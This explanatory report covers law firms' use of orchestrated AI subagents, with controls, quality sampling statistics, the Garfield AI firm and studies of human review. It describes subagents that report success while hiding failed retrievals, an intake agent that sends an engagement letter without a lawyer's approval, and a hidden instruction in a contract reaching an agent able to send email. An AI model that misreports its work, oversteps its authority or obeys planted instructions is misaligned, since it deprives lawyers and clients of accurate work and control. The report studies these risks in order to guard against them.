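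An orchestrator can give a subagent a precise assignment that is wrong. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems for the release years of several books, including the 2026 novel *The Night We Met*. The request listed the titles without saying that they were books, so the orchestrator had to guess. GPT-5, acting as orchestrator, told its subagent to find the release year of a song with the same title. The subagent correctly answered 2015 for the song, which was the wrong answer to the original question. A lawyer's request would be similarly ambiguous if it referred to "the agreement" with a supplier that had signed two.

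The subagent then depends on the context it receives. Suppose the lawyer has told the orchestrator to count a sale of the manufacturer's parent company as a change of control. If the orchestrator leaves this instruction out of one subagent's assignment, that subagent will apply a narrower test to its 20 contracts, and its list will look just like the others. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of agents with separate roles in company workflows, found that agents repeatedly handed over work without the text the next agent needed. In another case, an agent requested a quality check before creating the software branch to be checked. The check failed, and the agent did not request it again after creating the branch.

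Permissions can also be too broad. If subagents inherit all of the orchestrator's permissions, all 20 contract readers can send email, though none of them needs to. A hidden instruction in any of the 400 contracts could then reach an agent able to carry it out.

A subagent may report success on a job it has not completed. In the tests by Stojanovska and colleagues, the orchestrator received only the subagent's final answer. One subagent could not open a World Bank page and did not mention it, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that met the same obstacle. The two unreadable scans in the acquisition could go unreported in the same way.

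An orchestrator may merge conflicting results without reporting the conflict. One subagent might find a change-of-control clause in a 2019 contract while another reads the 2023 amendment that deleted it. Both report accurately, but the final report will be wrong unless the orchestrator connects the two documents. An orchestrator can also reject a correct result. In one run, a subagent correctly dated a novel to 2016, but the orchestrator rejected the answer because it had the year as 2022. Orchestrators challenged no more than about 0.3% of correct answers.

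### An engagement letter that no lawyer approved

A subagent can create legal duties as well as make errors. In a hypothetical from the Oregon State Bar, a lawyer gives a system the goal "engage a person to become a client". Without further human input, the system creates one agent to gather the person's information, a second to draft an engagement letter and a third to enter the information in the firm's client management system. If one of these agents decides that sending the letter would serve the goal, it may do so without consulting the lawyer.

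The firm could then owe duties of competence, diligence and communication to a recipient who reasonably believed they now had a lawyer. If that person owned one of the 400 suppliers and wanted help in a dispute with the manufacturer, the firm could have a conflict of interest between this new client and the buyer.

The agent that gathers information can create problems for the firm even if nobody sends a letter. Under Oregon's rules, a firm must protect what prospective clients disclose, and some disclosures can disqualify it from acting against them in the same or a related matter. The bar therefore advises lawyers to enter prospective clients promptly in the firm's conflict system. A cautious intake agent would collect only names and the general subject, then wait for the conflict check before asking for details.

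The bar suggests automatically notifying a responsible lawyer, which helps with conversations, and trained staff can do the review. But a notice that arrives after the letter has gone out can't prevent the problem. The bar also suggests having a lawyer approve autonomous actions, which would prevent it, as would giving the drafting agent no way to send anything.

The goal also needs rewriting. "Engage a person to become a client" suggests that the task ends when the person signs and leaves out the lawyer's decision whether to accept them. A safer task would end when a draft letter and the results of a conflict check are ready for the lawyer.

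### How much is lost from one handoff to the next?

A fact with a 98% chance of surviving each handoff has about an 82% chance of surviving ten (0.98^10). To have a 98% chance of surviving all ten, it would need about a 99.8% chance at each handoff.

Few legal tasks need ten handoffs in a row, but a report with many facts can lose some of them over a much shorter chain. In the acquisition, each of the 28 flags passes from a subagent to the orchestrator and then to the drafting subagent. If each handoff has a 98% chance of preserving a flag, any one flag has a 96% chance of reaching the report, but the chance that all 28 arrive is 32% (0.98^56).

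These illustrative figures assume that losses are independent and that nobody recovers a lost fact. In practice, an orchestrator might lose several flags at once by dropping a subagent's whole list. Ordinary software can also recover a missing flag by comparing the final report with the 20 original lists, no matter how many agents handled the flag in between.

Errors can also spread, because one agent's output becomes another's input. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models this spread much like an epidemic. In the simplified model, an error spreads at first if βρ(A) > δ, where β is the rate at which agents pass it along each connection, δ is the rate at which they drop it, and ρ(A) reflects how the agents are connected. If one orchestrator exchanges messages with 20 subagents, ρ(A) is √20, or about 4.5. Agents would then have to drop errors about 4.5 times as fast as they pass them along each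 connection to stop the early spread.

In the paper's tests, errors spread quickly through systems built around a hub and accumulated more slowly in decentralised ones. An orchestrator that mistakes the sale of the manufacturer's shares for a sale of its assets could give all 20 subagents the same wrong premise.

### What have researchers measured?

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) defined 14 kinds of failure after closely analysing 150 traces, then assembled more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven popular multi-agent frameworks. The failures fall into three groups: poor system design, including vague tasks and roles; misalignment between agents; and inadequate verification of the work. The traces show how such systems fail, but not how often a particular firm's system will fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories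 to agents that carry out investigations and found that verification failures strongly predicted failure of the whole task.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and agent arrangement, keeping the tools, prompts and computing budget the same. In the independent arrangement, several agents worked separately and software joined their results without checking them against each other. In the central arrangement, an orchestrator directed the agents and combined their work. The table gives each arrangement's relative change in success compared with a single agent.

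| Type of task | One agent's success rate | Independent agents | Central orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in a game | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The orchestrator did better than independent agents on five of the six types of task, but it clearly beat a single agent only in financial analysis. That work splits naturally into parts, such as company filings and news, while the planning task has to proceed in order. Reviewing 400 contracts is more like the financial work, and building one legal argument is probably more like the planning task. The software and command-line results are less certain because each combination had only 20 test cases.

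Kim and colleagues report that errors were amplified 17.2 times with independent agents and 4.4 times with an orchestrator. These numbers estimate the extra computation caused by coordination failures, not how much more often tasks failed. The task failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent, and the amplification measure did not significantly predict success after Kim and colleagues controlled for other factors.

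Kim and colleagues attribute the orchestrator's advantage to its checks on results before it combines them. *From Spark to Fire* found that errors spread quickly through a hub, perhaps because a hub without such checks passes every error directly to the other agents.

Stojanovska and colleagues compared delegation with a single agent on simple factual questions. They tested four models on four kinds of facts, from before and after the models' training data ended. Forced delegation, in which the orchestrator had to use subagents, did worse than the single agent in 21 of the 32 comparisons and better in 10. Both averaged 77% on older facts, but on newer facts the single agent averaged 75% and forced delegation 66%.

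The newer facts are the closer comparison for a law firm, because a model has normally not seen a client's confidential contracts in training. But the gap may be smaller in contract review, because a subagent that receives the right contract does not have to search the web for it. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also no longer current.

The same study links unreported failures to lower accuracy. When a website refused access to a page, single agents answered 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% for agents forced to delegate, though the affected questions may not have been equally hard in both groups. Stojanovska and colleagues also instructed subagents to report failed retrievals, but this brought only limited gains.

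Recent models can still perform worse with subagents than without them. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 166 workplace tasks, 77 of which it judged did not need subagents. GPT-5.6 Sol delegated work on 93.5% of those 77 tasks, compared with 16.8% for Kimi K3. With subagents available, most of the open models completed more tasks, usually at a higher cost, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 completed fewer. In more than half of the cases where a single agent succeeded but the system with subagents failed, a subagent's failure had spread to the final result.

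None of these three comparisons included legal work, and the traces collected by Cemri and colleagues came mainly from coding, mathematics and general agent tasks. A firm can get more relevant evidence by running a closed acquisition twice, once with a single agent and once with subagents, and comparing the clauses each system missed.

### What limits should a firm put on subagents?

Each subagent needs a written task with a test of completion that ordinary software can apply. In the acquisition, a subagent could be required to return one row for each of its 20 contracts. Each row would quote the clause, record that the subagent read every page and found none, or record that it could not open the file. The software would reject a result with only 18 rows. It should also compare the rows with the document system's log, because a subagent could report that it had read a file it never opened.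 Ding and colleagues also prevent subagents from declaring the overall task finished.

A subagent should have only those of its parent's permissions that its task requires. For example, if the orchestrator can read the whole deal folder and send email, a subagent that reads contracts should be able to open only its own 20 files and should not be able to send email. The software that starts the subagent has to enforce these limits. In Ding and colleagues' set-up, research subagents had read-only access, and the system granted terminal access only for tasks that needed it.

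Two agents with narrow permissions can still combine their access. A subagent could summarise a restricted memo for an orchestrator that cannot open the memo but can email the summary. A path policy therefore has to track information across handoffs and apply the memo's restrictions to the orchestrator when it receives the summary.

The firm also needs limits on the number and depth of subagents. If every agent can start 20 others, the three levels below the orchestrator can contain 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 agents. For most legal tasks, one level is probably enough, with no subagent allowed to start another. Limits on how long each agent runs help too. Ding and colleagues stopped an agent after 100 steps, two hours or six identical tool calls in a row, but they allowed up to 128 subagents to run at once. A firm that expects a lawyer to follow the work would need to allow far fewer at once.

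Subagents should return their results with sources. For a change-of-control clause, they should give the exact words, the page and the version of the contract. If two results conflict, the orchestrator can then reopen the contract, and it should give the lawyer a list of any conflicts it cannot resolve.

The firm should record which agent started each subagent, what task and permissions it received, what it returned, and which lawyer is responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious version, an independent registry that would tie every agent, including those created by other agents, to an identified legal person and allow the agent's authority to be revoked. The paper lists empirical validation as an open question. Keeping a record does not amount to supervision, since the firm in Oregon's example could link all three intake agents to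 a partner who did not know that a letter had gone out.

A subagent's authority should expire when its task ends, its time limit passes, or its parent agent stops. Otherwise, an intake agent could send the engagement letter after the lawyer had declined the client.

Even with these limits, the firm has to test the whole system. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a multi-agent system may fail in ways that its individual agents do not. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checks on each component cannot replace a check on the system, because accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. A test on a closed deal should therefore include unreadable files and contradictory amendments, to see whether the final report mentions them.

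### Can other agents do the supervising?

A lawyer can't follow 20 subagents at once, so a firm might use another agent to watch them. Ma and Nay proposed this for legal work in *A Supervisory AI Agent Approach to Responsible Use of GenAI*, a 2024 article published by Stanford. They compare a supervisory agent to the alarm that alerts a driver to take back control of an autonomous car. Nay is the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, which sells AI agents for regulatory compliance, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

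In one case study, a chat system answers questions about one area of regulation. One supervisory agent checks whether each question falls within that area. If a question does not, the system sends it and the AI's answer to a lawyer. Two other agents end the conversation if they detect a likely attack or, with at least moderate confidence, personal data entered by the user. The interface also labels each message as coming from a human or an AI.

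These rules leave a large gap, because none of the three agents calls a lawyer when a question falls within the system's area but the answer is wrong. The rule on personal data would also be unworkable in the acquisition, where nearly every contract contains a person's name. Ma and Nay suggest more broadly that supervisory agents could check whether proposed content and actions comply with the relevant rules, but their case study doesn't report error rates or false alarms.

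An agent supervising the subagents in the acquisition could compare each assignment with the lawyer's original instruction, look for conflicts between results, and notice when a subagent tries to use a tool that its task does not require. It should call the lawyer when an instruction has changed, a conflict remains, or a subagent has tried to contact someone outside the firm. Counting files and enforcing permissions are better left to ordinary software, since neither requires a language model's judgment.

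Later research on monitoring covers only part of this job. *LumiMAS* (2025) presents a real-time monitor for multi-agent systems, but it mostly examines departures from the task and breakdowns between agents. It leaves most verification failures to future work, although *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found that such failures strongly predicted a failed task.

A supervisory agent may also get little warning that something is wrong. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without any error signal. Other language models that were given both the final response and the correct answer could still disagree about the cause of the failure. A supervisory agent on a live matter would not have the correct answer, and it may miss the same problems as the agents it watches.

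Someone also has to check the supervisory agent. A lawyer who reviews only the cases it escalates will learn about its false alarms but not about what it misses. The firm can have a lawyer review a random sample of the work it let through, and can plant known faults in test matters, such as a missing instruction or an unread file. Even if the agent catches all 20 faults in a small test, its true miss rate for faults of that kind could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

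## How is quality tracked after launch?

A firm tracks the quality of its agents by recording errors and costs on live matters, rereading samples of finished work, and repeating a fixed set of tests whenever the system changes. Few legal departments seem able to do this yet. Williams cites a 2026 survey by Axiom, a legal services company, in which 83% of in-house legal leaders could not measure whether their spending on AI was working.

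### What should a firm measure on live work?

The most important figure is the number of serious errors per matter. The firm has to decide beforehand what counts as serious. In the acquisition, a serious error could be any mistake that might change the price, the terms or the client's decision to sign, such as a missed clause in the main supplier's contract. A misspelt company name would not count.

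The firm also needs to know how many chances the system had to make a mistake. Two misses in a deal with 30 clauses and two in a deal with 300 give the same number of misses per matter, but the miss rates are 6.7% and 0.7%.

| Measure | What the firm counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors | Mistakes that could affect the client's decision | The count depends on how hard anyone looks |
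| Misses found later | Omissions that come to light after the client has the work | Many take months to appear, and some never do |
| Corrections | Changes that lawyers make before release | The number also falls when lawyers read less carefully |
| Escalations | Questions and problems that the system refers to a lawyer | A fall may mean that the agent has stopped reporting problems |
| Blocked actions | Actions that the policy software stops | A rise may come from a new rule |
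| Cost and time | The agent's costs plus lawyers' time for review and repair | The agent's costs alone make the work look too cheap |

Omissions discovered later can easily go unrecorded. Suppose a supplier ends its contract four months after an acquisition closes, under a clause that the report left out. The lawyer who handles the dispute may never have worked on the acquisition, so the firm needs a simple way for that lawyer to report the omission to whoever keeps the quality figures.

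Each entry should also include the task, the type of document, the jurisdiction, and the versions of the model and its instructions. Williams wants these details included with every measurement, because a result from clean text does not apply to a 500-page scanned record.

### Why are user ratings and usage counts poor substitutes?

The lawyer in the acquisition would probably give the report a high rating. It arrives quickly, reads well, and is right about all 28 contracts it flags. The two missed clauses can't lower the rating because the lawyer doesn't know about them.

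Usage counts are an even less direct measure of quality. Lawyers may use a system more often because it is good, because a partner told them to, or because the firm cancelled the alternative.

The share of drafts that lawyers accept without changes has a similar weakness, although it seems more objective. According to Williams, a New York State Bar Association report advises legal aid organisations to track this share along with hours saved, staff satisfaction and error rates. He warns that a high acceptance rate may reflect a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer. To find out which, the firm can ask a second lawyer to reread a random selection of accepted drafts.

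Ratings are still somewhat useful as an early warning. If the property team's ratings suddenly drop after an update, someone should check how the system is handling leases.

### What can a sample of 100 contracts show?

Suppose a lawyer reads 100 contracts picked at random from the 372 marked clear. The chance that the sample includes neither of the two contracts with a missed clause is 272/372 × 271/371, or about 53%, so the lawyer has about a 47% chance of finding at least one.

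The lawyer does not know that there are only two misses, and a random sample of 100 could contain none even if there were several more. If there were ten, the sample would include none of them 4.2% of the time. If there were nine, the figure would be 5.8%. A clean sample therefore rules out ten or more misses at 95% confidence, but not nine. With nine misses, the system would have found only 28 of 37 clauses, or 76%.

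Even a sample that contains a miss gives only a rough estimate of the total. Each sampled contract represents 3.72 contracts in the full set, so finding one miss suggests about four in total and finding two suggests about seven, when the true number is two. On a single deal, sampling is mainly useful for detecting a system that is failing badly. A second search of all 372 contracts is better for finding one or two misses.

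A firm can learn more from samples by combining them across many similar deals. If lawyers reread 300 contracts marked clear and find no misses, the true miss rate among such contracts is below about 1% at 95% confidence. If the rate were 1%, they would find no misses in 300 contracts only 4.9% of the time (0.99^300). As a rule of thumb, when lawyers find no misses, the upper limit is three divided by the number of contracts reread. If they find one miss among the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

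A limit of 1% may be too high. On another 372 contracts marked clear, it would allow three or four missed clauses, whereas the system missed two in 372 (0.54%) in the acquisition. At that rate, the system would have about a 20% chance of getting through 300 checks without a miss.

The calculation works only if lawyers choose the contracts at random. Picking the ones that look difficult will probably catch more mistakes, but the results can't show how often the system fails on the rest. A firm can use both methods if it keeps the results separate. The calculation also assumes that the lawyer notices every miss in the sample, but human reviewers don't always do so.

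### How do litigators estimate what a search missed?

Litigators already use this kind of sampling in technology-assisted review, where software sorts the documents. In what is called an elusion test, lawyers read a random sample of the documents the software discarded to estimate how many relevant ones it missed.

Suppose the software finds 15,000 relevant documents and discards 100,000 others. Lawyers read 1,500 of the discarded documents and find that 15, or 1%, are relevant. This suggests that the software missed about 1,000 relevant documents, so it found 15,000 of about 16,000, or 94%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true share is probably between 90% and 96%.

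Williams writes that courts have accepted technology-assisted review based on such statistics for more than a decade. He says measurement works there because the set of documents is fixed, people can establish the right answer for a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate. He also points out that computing researchers developed the methods together with lawyers, whereas a law firm's private pilot usually leaves no lasting record that others can examine.

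For the supplier contracts, the firm should not judge quality only by the percentage of clauses found. The buyer has not agreed that finding 94% is enough, and one missed clause in the main supplier's contract may matter more than ten missed elsewhere. The firm should therefore weight the results by importance, or read the largest contracts in full and sample only the others.

### Do the same statistics apply to drafting?

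Williams does not think sampling can track the quality of generated documents, because each one is unique and a judgement about one does not generalise to others. Reviewing some drafts properly also takes as much work as writing them, so even checking a sample can take a lot of time. An error rate is not always the right standard either, because one invented case in a filed brief is a different kind of failure from a 5% miss rate in document review.

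A firm's overall error rate does not show whether a particular document contains an error. If 1% of its demand letters contain a serious error, a partner signing one letter still does not know whether that letter has one. A low error rate would also not excuse a lawyer from checking the citations in a court filing.

But statistics can describe a stream of similar documents. The 2,000 demand letters a firm sent last year are a fixed set, so lawyers can check 300 at random against the files and estimate how many of the 2,000 contain a serious error. The letters, like the supplier contracts, do not have to be identical. Williams himself wants tests to report how often a tool fails at each legal task, and that figure is useful only if results from some documents are evidence about others.

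A firm that does little work of the same kind can't estimate its error rate precisely. If it drafts 15 appeals a year and lawyers find no serious errors in any of them, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 18% at 95% confidence. The appeals may also differ so much from one another that a single rate means little.

Even a large sample is evidence only about the kind of work it came from. In an example from Williams, a lawyer has often used a tool to summarise short documents and now uses it to draft arguments from a larger set of long ones. The tool's good record on summaries is weak evidence of how well it will draft the arguments.

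### How can a firm detect drift?

Drift takes time to detect from live results because a system that misses 2 in 30 clauses on average will miss 4 or more on about one 30-clause deal in seven by chance alone.

Testing the agent on a fixed set of matters allows a better comparison because the documents stay the same. The firm can build the set from closed deals in which lawyers have already established the right answers, if its duties to those clients permit this. The set should include difficult material, such as unreadable scans, amendments that contradict the original contract, and change-of-control terms hidden in definitions. The firm runs the whole set before it adopts a new model, changes the agent's instructions or connects a new search tool.

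Suppose the test matters contain 150 change-of-control clauses. The old version misses eight and the new version misses 16. Both miss four of the same clauses, so the new version misses 12 that the old one found and finds four that the old one missed. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this unfavourable to the new one would occur about 4% of the time. This is fairly strong evidence of a decline, unless most of the 12 clauses come from copies of one standard contract, in which case the system may have repeated a single mistake. Running each version more than once also helps, because an agent can give different answers to the same task.

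The firm should check what the 12 clauses have in common before switching. If they are all in scanned contracts, it could use the new version for ordinary files and keep the old one for scans, as long as the supplier still offers the old version. The firm also needs separate results for each kind of work, because an overall improvement can hide a decline in one kind.

Testing only after announced changes is not enough. Williams, citing research on ChatGPT, says that performance is often unstable even within a named version of a model. He also mentions a proposal to rerun a "living benchmark" every quarter. Deloitte's *From AI autonomy to accountable action* similarly advises legal departments to review agents quarterly or at key milestones, and to revise their controls when an agent's scope, data sources or users change. Deloitte offers no measurements to support the quarterly interval. Quarterly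 review is a reasonable minimum for a firm that has to reassess its tools periodically under guidance like California's, but an agent that handles hundreds of matters a week needs more frequent tests.

The right answers can change too. Williams points out that an unchanged tool may start giving stale answers when a legislature amends a statute or a court overrules a case. Someone therefore has to update the answers in the test set, or the firm will mark outdated ones as correct.

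The test set also becomes less useful if staff adjust the agent's instructions until the agent passes. A firm can reduce this problem by hiding some test matters from the people who write the instructions and regularly adding clauses that the agent missed on live work.

### When should full review return?

A firm needs to choose its alert thresholds before it sees the results. Suppose that each month lawyers reread 200 contracts marked clear, and the usual miss rate is 0.5%. They expect one miss a month, and the firm has to decide how many misses above that should trigger an alert.

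If the threshold is three misses, chance alone will trigger it in 8% of months, or about once a year. If the miss rate rises to 2%, this threshold will detect the rise in the first month 76% of the time. A threshold of four causes a false alarm about once every four and a half years, but it detects the same rise in the first month only 57% of the time. An unnecessary month of extra checking usually does less harm than sending incomplete reports to clients, so three seems the better choice here.

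When the count reaches the threshold, the firm returns to full review for that kind of task. In the acquisition, a lawyer would read every contract before the report went out. The firm also has to recheck work that clients received after the last satisfactory sample, because the decline may have begun weeks earlier. It can go back to sampling once it has found the cause, rerun the test matters and collected a new series of good results under full review.

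Some events should bring back full review the first time they happen, such as an agent emailing one client's document to another client.

### How has Garfield AI checked its work?

Garfield AI, the debt-recovery firm that the English regulator authorised in 2025, is one of the few legal businesses to have publicly described how it would move from full checking to sampling. At launch, its founder, Philip Young, was checking every document the system generated. He told Legal Futures (*SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*) that he would adopt a "risk-based sampling approach" once he was confident in the results.

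In Law360's *AI-Powered Law Firm Sparks Debate On Legal Sector's Future* (2025), Young said he expected people to sample mainly higher-risk work. Software would check quality first and call in a person only when there was a problem or a doubt. The Law Gazette said that checking every output personally would clearly not be viable if the system became widely used. The regulator, the SRA, described greater oversight during the initial launch, which suggests that it expected checking to decrease later.

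Under this plan, the firm would learn little about the low-risk letters that the software passes. If the software misses a wrong sum in a simple payment reminder, no one would have a reason to open the letter. Reviewing a small random sample of those letters would show how often this happens.

In the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law*, an August 2025 interview, co-founder Daniel Long said that the team spent most of its time on testing. In some tests, the system simulates a user who may or may not have a small debt to recover, and the team checks whether it classifies that user correctly. On live claims, the software records each user's route through the process, and language models check for signs that something went wrong. Young said that the firm also had quarterly check-ins with the regulator.

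Young later became more cautious. After the High Court's *Mazur* ruling raised questions about who may conduct litigation, he said that a qualified solicitor still checked each document before it went out. According to Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*, he said he would recruit more solicitors if the system produced more documents than he could look at. The firm would build automated checks in addition to human oversight. Garfield does not appear to have announced since then that it has started sampling.

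Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* gives Garfield's own figures of more than 600 claims started and more than £500,000 recovered or resolved in just over a year. That is about 11 new claims a week, which one solicitor could plausibly check.

Young said at the launch that the firm could track the quality of its results mathematically, but the firm does not seem to have published an error rate. A solicitor who checks every document and records each correction would have the data to calculate one.

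The public evidence is mostly about outcomes. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) reports that a freelancer who paid Garfield about £400 won £7,000 at a trial on 14 May 2026. The system prepared the case, and a barrister argued it. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* (2026) notes that the judgment is unreported, so outsiders must rely largely on what Garfield and the barrister say about the quality of the papers. Young took it as a compliment that neither the judge nor the other side commented on the papers, but a judge decides who should win and does not normally assess the quality of the claimant's documents.

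A Channel 4 documentary tested quality more directly. Garfield and a trainee solicitor each prepared court documents for a builder who was owed £4,500, and the trainee's supervisor compared them without knowing who had written which. She preferred the trainee's because they contained more information. The builder said he would choose Garfield, which charged £100 before tax, compared with £900 for the trainee's four hours. One claim can't show how often Garfield's documents fall short, but the builder's satisfaction with the price would have revealed little about what the supervisor found missing.

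If Garfield starts sampling, it will have much more evidence about some types of document than others. Young says that defendants contest only about 2% to 5% of cases, and that these take the most time to check. At that share, 600 claims would include 12 to 30 contested ones. Even if solicitors had found no serious errors in them, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as 22% with 12 cases or 10% with 30, at 95% confidence. Letters before action are much more common, so the firm could justify sampling those while a solicitor continues to check every contested claim.

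## Can human reviewers keep up?

A lawyer can keep up with an agent's important actions and check the sources behind its finished work, but cannot follow every step or see what the agent left out. Large volumes strain human review even when no agent is involved. Staff at the Los Angeles Superior Court receive up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgment in debt cases, in which a creditor wins because the debtor has not responded. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) estimates that staff attorneys spend four minutes on each case. Trained law students who checked the same legal requirements for the study took 14.1 minutes. At that pace, 30,000 requests would take about 7,000 hours instead of 2,000. The court granted all 92 requests in a sample, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment.

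### What can a lawyer notice while an agent works?

A lawyer can approve each step an agent takes, watch the work and intervene, or keep only the final decision.

Suppose the subagents in the acquisition open each contract, search it and record the result. A lawyer who approves each of these three steps gets 1,200 requests, which take ten hours at 30 seconds each. The lawyer can notice that a subagent is about to open the wrong client's folder, but can't tell that it has misread a definition without reading the contract too. After several hundred harmless requests, the lawyer may start approving them without looking.

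A lawyer who watches the subagents makes fewer clicks but has more activity to follow. If each of the 20 subagents takes a step every 30 seconds, the lawyer sees 40 steps a minute. Nobody can read that many, so the lawyer has to rely on alerts and totals, which can show that a subagent has stopped, tried to use a blocked tool, or opened 18 files when it should have opened 20. The lawyer usually can't react quickly enough to stop a wrong email from being sent.

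A lawyer who makes only the final decision has time to read the report properly and check its 28 flags against the contracts. But the two missed clauses are not in the report, and the lawyer will learn of the two unreadable scans only if the report lists them.

A firm can combine these forms of oversight on one matter. The lawyer could approve each outgoing email, receive an alert when a subagent cannot open a file, and decide whether the report is ready.

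### What do New York's rules assume about review?

Williams, who works at the Appellate Division of New York's Supreme Court and at the University at Buffalo, examined whether anyone knows how well such review works. He studied documents that bind or guide people in New York's justice system, and grouped them into ten entries:

- the state's competence rule for lawyers, with its comment on technology
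- Part 161 of the court rules, on AI in court papers
- the courts' interim policy on AI for judges and staff
- the annual report of the courts' AI advisory committee
- the state bar's 2024 task force report on AI
- the state bar's 2026 report on AI and access to justice
- the state bar's 2026 ethics guidelines
- the New York City Bar's Formal Opinion 2024-5
- the ABA's Formal Opinion 512, because New York's documents rely on it
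- training materials for lawyers.

Part 161 took effect on 1 June 2026 and contains a model rule that individual judges may adopt. If a judge adopts it, anyone who files papers prepared with AI must "carefully review" them and make sure they contain no invented authorities.

Williams found that the documents give broadly the same instructions: understand the tool, verify its output, then review and certify the work. He argues that these duties amount to what automation researchers call *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers measure it by the share of correct output that people accept and the share of wrong output that they catch. A lawyer who approves the acquisition report as it stands accepts all 398 correct labels and catches neither of the two wrong ones, so the two rates are 100% and 0%.

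To decide how much to check, a lawyer needs to know how often a tool fails at a task, how serious the failures are, and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. The New York documents repeatedly call for such evidence. One set of training materials, for example, tells lawyers to ask whether a tool has a known error rate. Williams found that the documents prescribe procedures, such as written policies, private trials, human review, specialist advice and training, but do not supply the evidence. The state bar's ethics guidelines tell lawyers to vet tools for reliability and accuracy, even though they question whether lawyers can supervise something they don't understand and acknowledge that independent benchmarks are unavailable.

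Williams's study shows that New York's institutions require review without evidence of how many errors it catches. Because he did not test any reviewers, the study does not show that review fails. It also covers only one state and mainly concerns chat tools. Williams undervalues some procedures. For example, a lawyer who looks up every citation in a brief will find the invented cases without needing to know the tool's error rate. His criticism is stronger for omissions and subtle misreadings.

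### How well do people catch AI mistakes?

In the most useful experiment, Worledge and colleagues gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and asked each to review 12 debt cases, with a limit of ten minutes per case. A case file had about 55 pages, and the students had to decide whether it met each of seven legal requirements. In half of the reviews, the student worked alone. In the rest, the student also saw an AI system's recommendation on each requirement, with the supporting passage highlighted in the file.

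Students with the AI system were right about 94% of the time, compared with 88% for those without it, and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. The next table shows how many of the defective cases each group found.

| Type of defect | Defective cases | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should have prevented judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% |
| Should have reduced the amount | 18 | 61% | 94% |
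| Creditor could have corrected it | 44 | 86% | 89% |

For the most serious defects, the difference is a single case (eight out of 11 compared with nine), which could easily be chance.

These rates concern defects in the creditors' papers. Worledge and colleagues found that students caught most of the AI system's own mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. Their accuracy figures also show that students rejected some correct recommendations. The system was wrong on about 104 of 1,428 recommendations, and the students who used it made about 90 errors. If they caught more than half of the 104, fewer than 52 of their errors came from accepting a wrong recommendation, so at least about 38 came from rejecting a correct one.

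A lawyer supervising an agent has a harder job than these students had. The students reviewed one recommendation at a time, with a checklist and a highlighted passage to compare it with. An acquisition report has no highlighted passage for a clause that the system missed. But the students were new to the work, and experienced lawyers might do better.

Other trials with law students measured the quality of work done with AI, not how well people catch its errors. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that in a trial with 127 students, AI tools substantially improved the work on four of six assignments. Midwest Frontier AI describes a 2026 trial by four University of Minnesota law professors with about 100 students. One of the professors, Daniel Schwarcz, discusses what appears to be the same trial in the American Arbitration Association's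 *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* Students who used AI early in the exercise did better later, even without it. This suggests that using AI need not weaken the analytical ability lawyers need to review its output.

None of these trials tested lawyers supervising agents, and no such test is known. Williams notes that researchers outside law have spent decades measuring appropriate reliance in cockpits, control rooms and clinics, and that a recent review covers more than fifty studies of generative AI. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people were more likely to accept wrong recommendations when an AI system explained its reasoning. Giving people evidence they could check reduced the problem. This is another reason for subagents to quote the clause itself, since a persuasive explanation may make the lawyer less careful. A firm cannot tell from cockpit or clinic figures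 how many missed clauses its own lawyers would catch.

A firm can test whether its lawyers keep up by planting omissions in old reports, as it would to test a supervisory agent. If they catch 16 of 20, their estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 94%.

### Does good work make reviewers careless?

A reviewer may relax after reading several correct pages. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a lapse is especially dangerous because a language model can switch from correct law to invented cases after a long run of good output.

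Their evidence is a mathematical model of one simplified attention head, a component of a language model that weighs earlier text when choosing what comes next. The model has four types of text: facts, correct law, an unsettled legal question and fabrication. Each type has a vector, or list of numbers, **S**. At every step, the model calculates a weighted average **N** of the vectors of all the text so far and produces the type for which **S** · **N** is largest. In a simulated brief, it produces two pieces of factual text and six of correct law before a fabrication, so a lawyer who checked only the opening paragraphs would find nothing wrong.

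Restrepo and colleagues say that the unsettled question pulls the model towards fabrication, but in their example it delays fabrication. If the prompt contains only the two factual items, the same calculation gives a fabrication after two pieces of correct law instead of six. The result therefore depends heavily on the vectors they chose. They acknowledge that real language models are far more complex, and they did not test whether lawyers relax. Their example shows how such a switch could happen but does not measure how often it does.

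Coming across invented citations may make people more careful. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India, and those who had seen such citations reported checking more often. These self-reports may be unreliable, and more careful students may be more likely to notice invented citations in the first place. Still, a lawyer who spot-checks a long draft loses nothing by choosing passages from throughout the document.

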